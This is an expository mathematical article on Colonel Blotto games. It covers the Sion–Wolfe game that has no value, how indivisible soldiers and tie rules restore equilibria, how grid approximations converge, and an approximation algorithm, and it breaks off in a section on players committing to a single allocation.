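A Blotto game with divisible soldiers can have no value if one player starts with some troops fixed in place, and then sufficiently accurate approximate equilibria don't exist. *On a Game Without a Value*, a 1957 paper by Maurice Sion and Philip Wolfe, gives an example. In the classic game, the max-min and min-max values are equal for any forces, so approximate equilibria of any accuracy exist even when an exact one does not. Sion's minimax theorem applies to battlefield games with indivisible soldiers.

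### A head start on one battlefield

The maximiser picks a number $x$ from 0 to 1, and the minimiser picks a number $y$ from the same range. The maximiser's payoff is

$$K(x,y) = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if } x < y < x + \tfrac12,\\ 0 & \text{if } y = x \text{ or } y = x+\tfrac12,\\ 1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

This is a Blotto game with two equally valuable battlefields. Each player divides one unit between them, and the minimiser has another half unit that must stay on the second. If $x$ and $y$ are the amounts sent to the first battlefield, the maximiser has $1-x$ on the second against the minimiser's $\tfrac32 - y$. Score each battlefield as $1$ if the maximiser wins, $-1$ if the minimiser wins and 0 for a tie, then add 1 to the sum:

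| Minimiser's choice | First battlefield | Second battlefield | Sum plus 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $y < x$ | maximiser | minimiser | $1$ |
| $y = x$ | tie | minimiser | $0$ |
| $x < y < x+\tfrac12$ | minimiser | minimiser | $-1$ |
| $y = x+\tfrac12$ | minimiser | tie | $0$ |
| $y > x+\tfrac12$ | minimiser | maximiser | $1$ |

The last column equals $K(x,y)$. If each battlefield is worth $\tfrac12$ and the players split ties, the maximiser's share of the total value is $\tfrac{K+1}{4}$, so the change of scale makes no strategic difference.

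Aspect and Ewerhart (2026), in *Finite Approximations of the Sion–Wolfe Game*, mention older games without a value. In one by Abraham Wald, each player names a positive integer and the larger number wins. An opponent who knows a player's distribution can always name a number that is almost certain to be larger, so neither player can guarantee any positive probability of winning. Wald's game has no value because there is no largest integer, whereas players in the Sion–Wolfe game choose from a closed interval, as Blotto players do.

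### The two guarantees

The maximiser can guarantee $\tfrac13$ by choosing 0, $\tfrac12$ and 1 with equal probability. The payoffs against each possible $y$ are:

| Maximiser's $x$ | $y=0$ | $0<y<\tfrac12$ | $y=\tfrac12$ | $\tfrac12<y<1$ | $y=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0$ | $0$ | $-1$ | $0$ | $1$ | $1$ |
| $\tfrac12$ | $1$ | $1$ | $0$ | $-1$ | $0$ |
| $1$ | $1$ | $1$ | $1$ | $1$ | $0$ |
| **Average** | $\tfrac23$ | $\tfrac13$ | $\tfrac13$ | $\tfrac13$ | $\tfrac13$ |

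The minimiser can hold the payoff to $\tfrac37$ by choosing $\tfrac14$, $\tfrac12$ and 1 with probabilities $\tfrac17$, $\tfrac27$ and $\tfrac47$:

| Maximiser's $x$ | $y=\tfrac14$ | $y=\tfrac12$ | $y=1$ | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0$ | $-1$ | $0$ | $1$ | $\tfrac37$ |
| $0<x<\tfrac14$ | $-1$ | $-1$ | $1$ | $\tfrac17$ |
| $\tfrac14$ | $0$ | $-1$ | $1$ | $\tfrac27$ |
| $\tfrac14<x<\tfrac12$ | $1$ | $-1$ | $1$ | $\tfrac37$ |
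| $\tfrac12$ | $1$ | $0$ | $0$ | $\tfrac17$ |
| $\tfrac12<x<1$ | $1$ | $1$ | $-1$ | $-\tfrac17$ |
| $1$ | $1$ | $1$ | $0$ | $\tfrac37$ |

These strategies leave a gap between $\tfrac13$ and $\tfrac37$, and better strategies can't close it. Laraki, Renault and Sorin (2019) prove this in a solution in their textbook, *Mathematical Foundations of Game Theory*, by testing an arbitrary strategy against a few well-chosen replies.

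Take any mixed strategy of the maximiser, with guarantee $g$. Let $p$, $q$, $r$ and $s$ be the probabilities that $x$ is below $\tfrac12$, equal to $\tfrac12$, strictly between $\tfrac12$ and 1, and equal to 1. If the minimiser replies with $y=1$, the expected payoff is $p-r$. If the minimiser replies with an amount just below $\tfrac12$, the payoff approaches $-p+q+r+s$ as that amount approaches $\tfrac12$, because the chance that $x$ lies between the two shrinks to zero. The guarantee cannot exceed either number, so

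$$3g \;\le\; 2(p-r) + (-p+q+r+s) \;=\; p+q-r+s \;\le\; 1.$$

Hence $g \le \tfrac13$, and the max-min value is exactly $\tfrac13$.

Now take any mixed strategy of the minimiser, with ceiling $c$, and let the same letters stand for the probabilities of $y$. The maximiser gets $p+q+r$ by playing $x=1$ and at least $r+s-p$ by playing $x=0$. Amounts just below $\tfrac12$ bring the payoff as close as the maximiser likes to $p-q-r+s$. The ceiling is at least as large as each of these, so

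$$7c \;\ge\; 4(p+q+r) + 2(r+s-p) + (p-q-r+s) \;=\; 3p+3q+5r+3s \;\ge\; 3.$$

Hence $c \ge \tfrac37$, and the min-max value is exactly $\tfrac37$.

Both players have strategies that attain their best guarantees, so the only reason this game has no equilibrium is that the two guarantees differ. The difference is $\tfrac{2}{21}$, so in any pair of strategies at least one player can gain $\tfrac1{21}$ or more by deviating. As shares of the total value, the maximiser can guarantee $\tfrac13$ and the minimiser can hold the maximiser to $\tfrac5{14}$.

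### The contest just below one half

Each half of the proof uses a reply just below $\tfrac12$, and how close to $\tfrac12$ it must be depends on the strategy it answers. Aspect and Ewerhart attribute the gap to this competition to get closest to $\tfrac12$ while staying below it.

The minimiser wants to win both battlefields when the maximiser sends everything to the second. Any $y$ strictly between 0 and $\tfrac12$ does this, and a larger $y$ in this range also beats more of the maximiser's other choices, but $y=\tfrac12$ only ties on the second battlefield. The maximiser wants to win the second battlefield when the minimiser sends everything movable to the first. Any $x$ below $\tfrac12$ does this, but $x=\tfrac12$ only ties. If both players are below $\tfrac12$, the one closer to it wins the first battlefield. No amount below $\tfrac12$ is the closest to it, so once a player has fixed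 a distribution, the opponent can almost always get closer.

Aspect and Ewerhart found that, among head starts between a third of a unit and a whole unit, only a head start of exactly $\tfrac12$ leaves the game without a value. The game has an equilibrium with value $\tfrac12$ if the head start is between a third and a half, and one with value $\tfrac13$ if it is between a half and one. With a head start of 0.6, for example, the minimiser can send 0.55 to the first battlefield and still have 1.05 on the second, more than the maximiser's whole force. A maximiser who sends more than 0.55 to the first battlefield loses both if the minimiser sends everything there, unless the maximiser has also sent everything there, so the contest just below $\tfrac12$ no longer matters.

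So the gap is fragile, and we can't conclude that head starts generally destroy the value of a Blotto game. But the example shows that randomising over divisible forces does not by itself guarantee that the two values are equal.

### Ties that a player has no troops left to break

A player can break most ties by moving a little force from somewhere else, but this can be impossible when the player has no force elsewhere to move. Two unbreakable ties matter in the Sion–Wolfe game, and both occur when the maximiser has a whole unit on one battlefield and faces exactly one unit there.

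- **On the first battlefield, $x=y=1$.** Both players have sent everything they can move, so neither can add to it. A player who takes a little away loses the battlefield and gets nothing in return: the minimiser already holds the second battlefield, and the maximiser cannot win it with a sliver against half a unit.
- **On the second battlefield, $x=0$ and $y=\tfrac12$.** The maximiser has nothing to add. The minimiser can win by moving a sliver over from the first battlefield, but this takes the minimiser below $\tfrac12$ there, where a maximiser could outbid them.

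In the classic game with equal forces and two equal battlefields, two players who both send everything to the first battlefield also tie. If one of them moves a small part of their force to the second battlefield, they lose the first but win the second, so the result is still a tie. The head start removes this offsetting win.

The argument Bichler and Ghosh used to prove that the two values are equal in the classic game also fails in the Sion–Wolfe game. It relies on the stronger player always being able to move a small amount of force off a battlefield and still have more there than the weaker player's entire force. The Sion–Wolfe minimiser is stronger overall, with 1.5 units against 1, but can put at most one unit on the first battlefield, and so can never have more there than the maximiser's entire force.

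### The same game with indivisible forces

If the players can move their units only in fixed steps, the game is a finite table and von Neumann's theorem guarantees an equilibrium. With steps of half a unit, the payoffs are:

| Maximiser \ Minimiser | $0$ | $\tfrac12$ | $1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **$0$** | $0$ | $0$ | $1$ |
| **$\tfrac12$** | $1$ | $0$ | $0$ |
| **$1$** | $1$ | $1$ | $0$ |

A maximiser who chooses 0 or 1 with equal probability expects $\tfrac12$ in every column. A minimiser who chooses $\tfrac12$ or 1 with equal probability holds the maximiser to $\tfrac12$, 0 and $\tfrac12$ in the three rows. The value is therefore $\tfrac12$. This is more than the minimiser would have to concede with divisible soldiers, because here the minimiser cannot choose a number strictly between 0 and $\tfrac12$.

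With steps of a quarter unit, the maximiser's best strategy is to choose 0, $\tfrac14$ and 1 with probabilities $\tfrac15$, $\tfrac15$ and $\tfrac35$. The minimiser's is to choose $\tfrac14$, $\tfrac12$ and 1 with the same probabilities. The last row and the last column give the expected payoffs against these mixtures:

| Maximiser \ Minimiser | $0$ | $\tfrac14$ | $\tfrac12$ | $\tfrac34$ | $1$ | Against the minimiser's mixture |
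|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **$0$** | $0$ | $-1$ | $0$ | $1$ | $1$ | $\tfrac25$ |
| **$\tfrac14$** | $1$ | $0$ | $-1$ | $0$ | $1$ | $\tfrac25$ |
| **$\tfrac12$** | $1$ | $1$ | $0$ | $-1$ | $0$ | $\tfrac15$ |
| **$\tfrac34$** | $1$ | $1$ | $1$ | $0$ | $-1$ | $-\tfrac15$ |
| **$1$** | $1$ | $1$ | $1$ | $1$ | $0$ | $\tfrac25$ |
| **Against the maximiser's mixture** | $\tfrac45$ | $\tfrac25$ | $\tfrac25$ | $\tfrac45$ | $\tfrac25$ | |

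The smallest number in the last row and the largest in the last column are both $\tfrac25$, which is therefore the value of the game. In this game the players cannot keep moving closer to $\tfrac12$ from below, because $\tfrac14$ is the largest choice below $\tfrac12$ and both can make it.

Aspect and Ewerhart solved the game for every finer grid. If each player has an even number of movable soldiers, at least four, the value is $\tfrac25$, and the strategies are the same as above with the last step before $\tfrac12$ in place of $\tfrac14$. If the number is odd and at least five, the head start is a whole number of soldiers plus a half, so nobody can tie on the second battlefield, and the value is $\tfrac37$. Rounding the head start to whole soldiers also changes the value. With nine soldiers each, the value is $\tfrac13$ for a head start of five and $\tfrac12$ for a head start of four.

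They also considered games in which only one player's force is indivisible, again with an even number of soldiers, at least four. If the maximiser's force is indivisible and the minimiser's is divisible, the value is $\tfrac13$. If the minimiser's force is indivisible and the maximiser's is divisible, the value is $\tfrac37$. The player with the divisible force can always choose a point between the last step and $\tfrac12$, and so wins the contest there. Both games have an equilibrium, so making one army indivisible is enough to restore it.

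### Changing the tie rule

In the classic game, the usual remedy for a missing equilibrium is to change the tie rule. *Approximate Equilibria in Generalized Colonel Blotto and Generalized Lottery Blotto Games* (2019) groups the common rules into one family, where a given player wins each tie with a fixed probability. It lists Roberson's rule as the case where the stronger player wins every tie. Roberson and Kvasov describe a narrower version, where the stronger player wins a tie only if the weaker player has put their whole force on that battlefield, and a coin toss settles other ties.

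With three equal battlefields and forces of 1 and $\tfrac12$, either version restores the missing equilibrium. The value stays at $\tfrac79$, because the rule gives the tie at $\tfrac12$ to a player who could have won it anyway by sending slightly more soldiers.

Simon and Zame (1990), in *Discontinuous Games and Endogenous Sharing Rules*, treat such a rule as part of the solution because, they argue, payoffs usually jump where the underlying problem leaves something undetermined, such as who gets the prize in a tie. They define a solution as a sharing rule together with mixed strategies from which no player gains by deviating, and they prove that such a solution always exists in their model. The rule may treat ties differently depending on the amount at which players tie.

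For the Sion–Wolfe game, we can find several solutions by hand by changing only the two ties at a whole unit and splitting all others:

| Tie rule at one unit | Maximiser's $x$ | Minimiser's $y$ | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimiser wins on the second battlefield | $0$ or $1$, with probabilities $\tfrac13$ and $\tfrac23$ | $\tfrac12$ or $1$, with probabilities $\tfrac13$ and $\tfrac23$ | $\tfrac13$ |
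| Minimiser wins on both battlefields | $0$ or $1$, equally likely | $\tfrac12$ or $1$, equally likely | $0$ |
| Maximiser wins on the first battlefield | $1$ | anything | $1$ |

Under the first rule, $K(0,\tfrac12)$ falls from 0 to $-1$. The maximiser's mixture still earns at least $\tfrac13$ against every $y$. The minimiser's mixture concedes $-\tfrac13+\tfrac23=\tfrac13$ if the maximiser sends less than $\tfrac12$ to the first battlefield, $\tfrac13$ if the maximiser sends everything there, and at most 0 otherwise. The minimiser no longer has to go below $\tfrac12$ to beat $x=0$, so the contest disappears. The value is $\tfrac13$, the same as the old max-min value, because the minimiser could already win this tie with a very small amount of force.

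The second rule is Roberson's narrower one, applied to a game with a head start. It also awards the minimiser the tie at $x=y=1$, which the minimiser could not have broken, and the value drops to 0, well below anything the minimiser could achieve before. The third rule gives that tie to the maximiser, who then gets 1 by sending everything to the first battlefield. Simon and Zame's approach therefore yields an equilibrium, but its value can be anywhere from 0 to 1 depending on the solution chosen, so a player facing a fixed rule that splits every tie learns little from it.

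Some other repairs change more than the ties. *A Knife-Point Case for Sion and Wolfe's Game* (Boudreau and Schwartz, 2019) changes the payoff at the single point $x=1$, $y=0$ from 1 to 0. Both players then have an equilibrium strategy that chooses 0, $\tfrac12$ and 1 with equal probability, and the value is $\tfrac13$. In the Blotto version, this point gives the maximiser one unit against none on the first battlefield and the minimiser 1.5 units against none on the second. Neither battlefield is tied, so no rule about ties could justify the change.

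Another approach restricts or enlarges the set of mixed strategies. Aspect and Ewerhart cite Thiruvenkatachari Parthasarathy, who obtained a solution by requiring one player to use a distribution with a density, which puts no positive probability on any single amount. Elena Yanovskaya and Jürgen Kindler instead allowed generalised probabilities that can be concentrated "just below $\tfrac12$" without giving any particular number positive probability. If both players concentrate their probability there, the expected payoff can depend on whose choice one averages over first, because nothing determines which player is closer to $\tfrac12$.

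## Do ever finer discrete games lead to the continuous one?

Cutting each soldier into ten parts, then a hundred, and so on, approximates a divisible army. Each resulting game is finite, so it has an equilibrium, which a linear program can find. These games lead to the divisible one only if their values approach its value and their equilibrium strategies still do well against an opponent who can split soldiers more finely.

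The Sion–Wolfe game fails the first test because it has no value when soldiers are divisible. In the winner-takes-all game without head starts, the discrete values approach the continuous value and often equal it even on quite coarse grids, but the strategies converge less reliably.

### Forces of 1 and two thirds

Take two battlefields worth $\tfrac12$ each and divisible forces of 1 and $\tfrac23$. As with forces of 1 and $\tfrac34$, the stronger player wins both battlefields by outnumbering the weaker player on the first by less than the difference between their total forces, which here is $\tfrac13$. If the weaker player sends $y$ to the first battlefield and the stronger player sends $x$, the stronger player earns 1 when $y < x < y+\tfrac13$, $\tfrac34$ when $x$ equals $y$ or $y+\tfrac13$, and $\tfrac12$ otherwise.

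In one equilibrium, the stronger player sends $\tfrac29$, $\tfrac12$ or $\tfrac79$ to the first battlefield with equal probability, and the weaker player sends 0, $\tfrac13$ or $\tfrac23$ with equal probability. The stronger player then earns:

| Stronger \ Weaker | $0$ | $\tfrac13$ | $\tfrac23$ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\tfrac29$ | $1$ | $\tfrac12$ | $\tfrac12$ | $\tfrac23$ |
| $\tfrac12$ | $\tfrac12$ | $1$ | $\tfrac12$ | $\tfrac23$ |
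| $\tfrac79$ | $\tfrac12$ | $\tfrac12$ | $1$ | $\tfrac23$ |

The stronger player cannot do better with another amount. The weaker player's three choices produce the windows 0 to $\tfrac13$, $\tfrac13$ to $\tfrac23$ and $\tfrac23$ to 1, which do not overlap. Any $x$ inside a window earns 1 against one choice and $\tfrac12$ against the other two, an average of $\tfrac23$. At $\tfrac13$ or $\tfrac23$, $x$ is at the end of two windows, so it earns $\tfrac34$ against two choices and $\tfrac12$ against the third, which also averages $\tfrac23$. At 0 or 1 it averages only $\tfrac7{12}$.

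The weaker player cannot do better either, because every window contains at least one of the stronger player's three amounts. The window contains $\tfrac29$ if $y < \tfrac29$, $\tfrac12$ if $\tfrac29 \le y < \tfrac12$, and $\tfrac79$ if $y \ge \tfrac12$. The stronger player therefore expects at least $\tfrac23$, which is the value of the game.

Gross and Wagner give a family of optimal strategies for the stronger player, who plays $p$, $p+\tfrac13$ and $p+\tfrac23$ with equal probability, for any $p$ strictly between 0 and $\tfrac13$. The strategy above is not one of them, since its amounts are only $\tfrac5{18}$ apart. *Waging simple wars* (Macdonell and Mastronardi, 2015) describes all equilibria of every game with two battlefields.

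With indivisible soldiers, the same ratio of forces can give different results at different sizes. The stronger player gets $\tfrac58$ with three soldiers against two, but $\tfrac23$ with six against four. In the larger game, the stronger player sends 1, 3 or 5 soldiers to the first battlefield, the weaker player sends 0, 2 or 4, and the argument about windows applies as before. With three against two, each window is one soldier wide and has no whole number strictly inside it, so the stronger player cannot win both battlefields without splitting a soldier.

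### When indivisibility changes the value on two battlefields

The same reasoning applies to any game with two equal battlefields. Let the armies have $A$ and $B$ soldiers, let $d = A - B$ be the stronger player's lead, and let $A = md + r$, where $r$ is the remainder from 0 to $d-1$. With divisible soldiers, the stronger player's share is $\tfrac12 + \tfrac1{2m}$.

The weaker player can always hold the stronger one to this with whole soldiers, by sending $0, d, 2d, \ldots, (m-1)d$ to the first battlefield with equal probability. The stronger player can guarantee it by sending $p, p+d, \ldots, p+(m-1)d$, provided $r < p < d$. If $p \ge d$, the lowest amount misses the window at $y=0$, and if $p \le r$, the highest misses the window at $y=B$.

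Such a whole number $p$ exists unless $r = d-1$, that is, unless $A+1$ is a multiple of the lead. When it exists, both strategies use whole soldiers and work against every opposing allocation, whole or fractional, so the value is the same whether one army, both or neither is divisible.

The exceptions can go several ways. The stronger player's share in five small games is:

| Soldiers | Neither divisible | Only the stronger army | Only the weaker army | Both |
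|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 against 2 | $\tfrac58$ | $\tfrac23$ | $\tfrac58$ | $\tfrac23$ |
| 4 against 3 | $\tfrac58$ | $\tfrac58$ | $\tfrac35$ | $\tfrac58$ |
| 5 against 3 | $\tfrac{17}{24}$ | $\tfrac34$ | $\tfrac7{10}$ | $\tfrac34$ |
| 3 against 1 | $\tfrac78$ | $1$ | $\tfrac78$ | $1$ |
| 6 against 4 | $\tfrac23$ | $\tfrac23$ | $\tfrac23$ | $\tfrac23$ |

With three soldiers against one, a stronger player who can split soldiers sends one and a half to each battlefield and wins both. A player limited to whole soldiers must send at most one soldier to one of the battlefields, where the opponent may tie. A weaker player with three soldiers also gains from being able to split individual soldiers when the opponent has four or five. Sending 0, $1\tfrac12$ or 3 soldiers to the first battlefield with probabilities $\tfrac25$, $\tfrac15$ and $\tfrac25$, and the rest to the second, limits an opponent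 with whole soldiers to an expected payoff of $\tfrac35$ if it has four soldiers and $\tfrac7{10}$ if it has five.

In these games, divisibility can raise the stronger player's payoff by as much as $\tfrac18$ of the total value, but the weaker player's by at most $\tfrac1{40}$. If only the stronger army is divisible, the game always has the same value as when both armies are, because the weaker player can do equally well with whole soldiers.

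If both players split each soldier in two, all the exceptions disappear. The armies then have $2A$ and $2B$ units and the lead is $2d$. Since $2A+1$ is odd, it cannot be a multiple of $2d$. So on two equal battlefields, the finite game has exactly the same value as the divisible game after one refinement.

### Values on three or more battlefields

With more battlefields the values usually differ a little. Hart's General Lotto game, where the budget only has to hold on average, explains most of the difference. Let the stronger player have an average of $a = m+\alpha$ soldiers per battlefield, where $m$ is a whole number and $0 \le \alpha < 1$, and let the weaker player have an average of $b \le m$. With divisible soldiers and equal battlefields, the stronger player's share in this game is $1 - \tfrac{b}{2a}$. With whole soldiers it is

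$$1 - \frac b2\left(\frac{1-\alpha}{m} + \frac{\alpha}{m+1}\right).$$

The two are equal when $a$ is a whole number. In between, the second is a straight line joining the values at $m$ and $m+1$, because the stronger player can do no better than mix a strategy for an average of $m$ soldiers with one for $m+1$. The divisible share rises ever more slowly as $a$ grows, so its curve lies above the line. The gap is

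$$\frac{b\,\alpha(1-\alpha)}{2m(m+1)(m+\alpha)},$$

which is at most $\tfrac{1}{8m(m+1)}$. With ten soldiers per battlefield, it is never more than about a tenth of a percent of the total value.

Dziubiński shows when this gap carries over to the Blotto game. It does so exactly if the weaker army is even and large enough, at least $2m$ soldiers in all. If the weaker army is odd, the stronger player benefits, because the weaker player cannot use the best General Lotto distribution. On three battlefields, this benefit outweighs the loss in some games, so the stronger player does better than with divisible soldiers. Their share in some games with three equal battlefields, calculated from Dziubiński's formulas, is:

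| Ratio of forces | 10 soldiers for the stronger player | 20 soldiers | 40 soldiers | Divisible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.6528 | 0.6481 | 0.6496 | 0.65 |
| 0.8 | 0.5926 | 0.5979 | 0.5995 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.5509 | 0.5476 | 0.5495 | 0.55 |

In the first and third rows, the weaker player has an odd number of soldiers (7 or 9) in the smallest game, and the stronger player's share starts above the divisible value. Doubling the armies gives the weaker player an even number, and the stronger player's share drops below the divisible value, then rises towards it as the armies grow further.

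The difference can be larger in lopsided games. Suppose that 22 soldiers face 4 on five equal battlefields. With divisible soldiers, the stronger player sends 4.4 to each battlefield and wins everything. With whole soldiers, the stronger player can send $(5,5,5,5,2)$ in random order, and the weaker player then wins at most 0.04 of the total value on average. The weaker player can guarantee that average by sending all four soldiers to a random battlefield, because 22 soldiers are not enough to put five on every battlefield.

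Dziubiński's formula for this case gives the weaker player 0.06, but this must be a mistake, since the allocation above holds them to 0.04. The proof omits the case where a player largely gives up one battlefield to secure the others. If both players cut each soldier in two, the weaker player's share falls to 0.02, and if they cut each soldier in three, it falls to zero, as in the divisible game.

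### A bad equilibrium on every grid

The strategies can be unsafe even when the values agree. Bichler and Ghosh prove this for forces of 1 and $\tfrac23$. They restrict both players to multiples of $\tfrac1{3q}$, for a whole number $q \ge 3$, so the stronger player has $3q$ soldiers and the weaker player has $2q$. Neither force needs rounding to fit this grid.

The weaker player sends 0, $q$ or $2q$ soldiers to the first battlefield with equal probability, matching the earlier optimal strategy of 0, $\tfrac13$ or $\tfrac23$. The stronger player sends $q-1$, $q+1$, $2q$ or $2q+1$ with probabilities $\tfrac13$, $\tfrac16$, $\tfrac13$ and $\tfrac16$. These strategies form an exact equilibrium of the game with whole soldiers, and the stronger player's expected payoff is $\tfrac23$.

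For $q=4$, the armies have 12 and 8 soldiers. The weaker player's payoffs from two whole-soldier allocations and one fractional allocation are:

| Stronger player's allocation | Probability | Weaker sends $(3,5)$ | Weaker sends $(4,4)$ | Weaker sends $(3\tfrac12, 4\tfrac12)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(3,9)$ | $\tfrac13$ | $\tfrac14$ | $\tfrac12$ | $\tfrac12$ |
| $(5,7)$ | $\tfrac16$ | $0$ | $0$ | $0$ |
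| $(8,4)$ | $\tfrac13$ | $\tfrac12$ | $\tfrac14$ | $\tfrac12$ |
| $(9,3)$ | $\tfrac16$ | $\tfrac12$ | $\tfrac12$ | $\tfrac12$ |
| **Expected payoff** | | $\tfrac13$ | $\tfrac13$ | $\tfrac5{12}$ |

The other seven whole-soldier allocations earn $\tfrac13$ or less, so the weaker player has no reason to switch to any of them. Splitting one soldier raises the payoff by $\tfrac1{12}$ of the total value. The allocation $(3\tfrac12,4\tfrac12)$ beats the 3 soldiers on the first battlefield in the first row and the 4 on the second battlefield in the third row. With whole soldiers, the weaker player can beat one of these but at best tie the other, because beating both takes $4+5=9$ soldiers and the weaker player has 8.

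The same deviation works for every $q$. The weaker player sends $q-\tfrac12$ soldiers to the first battlefield to beat $q-1$, and $q+\tfrac12$ to the second to beat $q$. The beaten forces total $2q-1$, which leaves the weaker player one soldier to spare. Splitting that soldier between the battlefields is enough to win both, but if soldiers are indivisible, winning both requires two extra soldiers.

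A finer grid shrinks the spare soldier, whose force is only $\tfrac1{3q}$, but does not reduce the gain from splitting it. Splitting it turns a tie into a win with probability $\tfrac13$, which raises the expected payoff by $\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac14 = \tfrac1{12}$. The old strategy does fail on the finer grid, since $(3\tfrac12,4\tfrac12)$ becomes the whole-soldier allocation $(7,9)$ when $q$ doubles from 4 to 8. But the finer game has a new equilibrium of the same kind, with the stronger player's amounts again one soldier away from safety.

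Against divisible soldiers, this strategy guarantees the stronger player only $\tfrac7{12}$. As $q$ grows, the four amounts approach $\tfrac13$ and $\tfrac23$, and the strategy approaches a coin toss between $(\tfrac13,\tfrac23)$ and $(\tfrac23,\tfrac13)$. This coin toss was optimal with three soldiers against two, but with divisible soldiers it guarantees only $\tfrac58$. A sequence of exact equilibria can therefore converge to a pair of strategies that is not an equilibrium. Glicksberg's proof needs continuous payoffs to rule this out.

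### Other equilibria on the same grids

The problem is with this particular equilibrium, since the grids also have good ones. If $q$ is divisible by six, then $\tfrac29$, $\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac79$ are all multiples of $\tfrac1{3q}$, so the equilibrium that uses them is available on the grid and is exact in both the finite and the divisible game. Gross and Wagner's family provides a good equilibrium on every grid in the example, in which the stronger player sends 1, $q+1$ or $2q+1$ soldiers to the first battlefield with equal probability.

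The strategy with $\tfrac29$, $\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac79$ also works when its amounts are rounded to any fine enough grid. Whatever $y$ the weaker player chooses, at least one of the three amounts is inside the window by a margin of at least $\tfrac1{36}$, so a player can move each amount by less than $\tfrac1{36}$ and still guarantee $\tfrac23$. The four-amount strategy has no such margin.

These equilibria all give the same payoff on the grid, so a linear program provides no basis for choosing among them. Bichler and Ghosh say that carefully choosing or modifying the grid equilibrium might always give a good strategy for the divisible game, but that this is not obvious and would need its own construction and proof.

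### Letting the opponent tie or just exceed each amount

Their own method keeps the problem finite but gives the opponent more options than a grid would. Suppose a player's strategy uses only finitely many amounts on each battlefield. How well an opponent's force does there depends only on which of those amounts it exceeds and whether it ties one. So on each battlefield, the opponent need only consider sending exactly $t$ or slightly more, for each of those amounts $t$ and for $t = 0$.

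A combination of these options is affordable if the chosen amounts $t_1, \dots, t_n$ satisfy

$$t_1 + \dots + t_n \le c,$$

where $c$ is the opponent's force, and the inequality must be strict if the opponent means to exceed any of the amounts. Any positive surplus will do, because the opponent can divide it among all the battlefields where they want to exceed an amount. Picking one allocation for each affordable combination gives a finite list that contains a best reply among all divisible allocations.

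In the game with 12 soldiers against 8, the amounts 3 and 4 add up to 7, so 8 soldiers are enough to exceed both. The list of deviations therefore includes the fractional one, and a calculation that includes it gives the four-amount strategy its true guarantee of $\tfrac7{12}$. This is less than the $\tfrac23$ that another strategy guarantees.

To choose which amounts the player may use, Bichler and Ghosh measure accuracy by probability instead of by distance. They start with any good strategy and, on each battlefield, sort the possible forces into, say, ten equally likely groups. They then replace every force by the smallest one in its group. For example, a force that is uniform on $[0,\tfrac23]$ becomes one of $0, \tfrac1{15}, \tfrac2{15}, \dots, \tfrac9{15}$.

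Rounding down never exceeds the budget. It raises the opponent's chance of winning any battlefield by at most $\tfrac1{10}$, whatever force the opponent sends, and so raises the opponent's payoff by at most $\tfrac1{10}$ of the total value. Using more groups makes this loss as small as we like. Rounding to the nearest point of a uniform grid has no comparable bound, because a tiny movement can turn many ties into losses at once.

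The rounded amounts depend on a good strategy that the algorithm has not yet found, and they may be irrational. But the opponent's best payoff depends only on the order of the amounts on each battlefield and on which sums of amounts fit within the opponent's force. Any amounts that preserve these comparisons and respect the player's own budget work equally well. The comparisons are linear equations and inequalities with small whole coefficients, so they have a solution in fractions with denominators below a computable bound. The algorithm can therefore use all fractions between 0 and 1 with denominators below that bound, even though the good strategy is still unknown.

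This list also implies that, for any two unequal forces in a rational ratio, the values of the finite games converge to the value of the divisible game if each grid refines the one before and every fraction eventually appears on some grid. For any given accuracy, the list is finite, so some uniform grid contains every fraction on the list, and so does every refinement of that grid. On such a grid, each player has a strategy nearly as good as their best one in the divisible game, even against an opponent who is not restricted to the grid. The value of the finite game is therefore close to the value of the divisible game.

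### What the approximation scheme guarantees

The lists are too long to write out, so the algorithm searches them indirectly by simulating repeated play between the player's allocations and the opponent's replies. In each round it adjusts the probabilities of different forces on each battlefield, then picks complete allocations that stay as close as possible to those probabilities and respect the budget. Picking an allocation is like packing a knapsack, where each battlefield offers items with a weight and a value, and the total weight is limited. The final strategy draws uniformly at random from the player's selected allocations.

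The algorithm does this once for each player, which is enough because the max-min and min-max values are equal.

The algorithm uses two simplifications to shorten the calculation. It merges the least valuable battlefields into fewer representative ones and spreads the forces out again afterwards. It also replaces the ratio of the forces with a nearby simpler fraction. Because a slightly larger force may let the opponent gain an extra win, the algorithm adjusts the amounts in the finished strategies so that the original forces don't make any damaging new combination of wins possible for the opponent.

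The result is a fully polynomial-time approximation scheme, a method whose running time grows only polynomially with the length of the input and with $1/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error. For any rational battlefield values, any rational ratio of forces and any $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1, it produces a strategy for each player such that neither can gain more than $\varepsilon$ of the total value by switching to any other strategy, including strategies that split soldiers in ways the algorithm never listed. Every allocation a player draws respects the budget. With $n$ battlefields, the number of arithmetic operations grows, apart from logarithmic factors, as

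$$n + \frac{\min(n, 1/\varepsilon)^2}{\varepsilon^5}.$$

For a fixed error, this is almost proportional to the number of battlefields, but it grows quickly as the error shrinks. With three battlefields and an error of one percent, the second term is $9 \times 10^{10}$, before constant and logarithmic factors. Halving the error multiplies that term by 32, or by 128 if there are enough battlefields that $1/\varepsilon$ is the smaller number in the formula.

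The guarantee holds even in games with no exact equilibrium, such as the one with three equal battlefields and forces of 1 and $\tfrac12$.

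## What happens when players must commit to one division of divisible soldiers?

A player who randomises over allocations must be ready to carry out any of them. Afiouni and colleagues note that this can be impractical or undesirable in security work, and in their analysis of battlefield games with divisible soldiers, each player commits to a single allocation. Players may still randomise over their actions on each battlefield after allocating their soldiers.

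They also have mathematical reasons for studying fixed allocations. A fixed allocation is a short list of numbers, so a computer can store it exactly and often find it efficiently, whereas a random strategy over a continuum of allocations may have no finite description. They call fixed allocations a natural starting point and leave randomised ones to future work.

With indivisible soldiers, however, their players can randomise over allocations. Their summary table lists an equilibrium for the two-sided game with indivisible soldiers under the sum objective, but none in general for the same game with divisible soldiers. The two entries differ both in whether soldiers can be split and in whether players can randomise, so we have to change one at a time to see which difference matters.

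### A game that needs a coin toss

The example behind their two-sided result has two battlefields, and each player has only one action on each. The maximiser has 2 units of force and the minimiser has 1. Each battlefield pays the maximiser's surplus there, or nothing if the minimiser has more. If the maximiser sends $x$ to the first battlefield and the minimiser sends $y$, the total payoff is

$$\max(x-y,\,0) + \max(1-x+y,\,0) = \max(1,\; x-y,\; 1-x+y).$$

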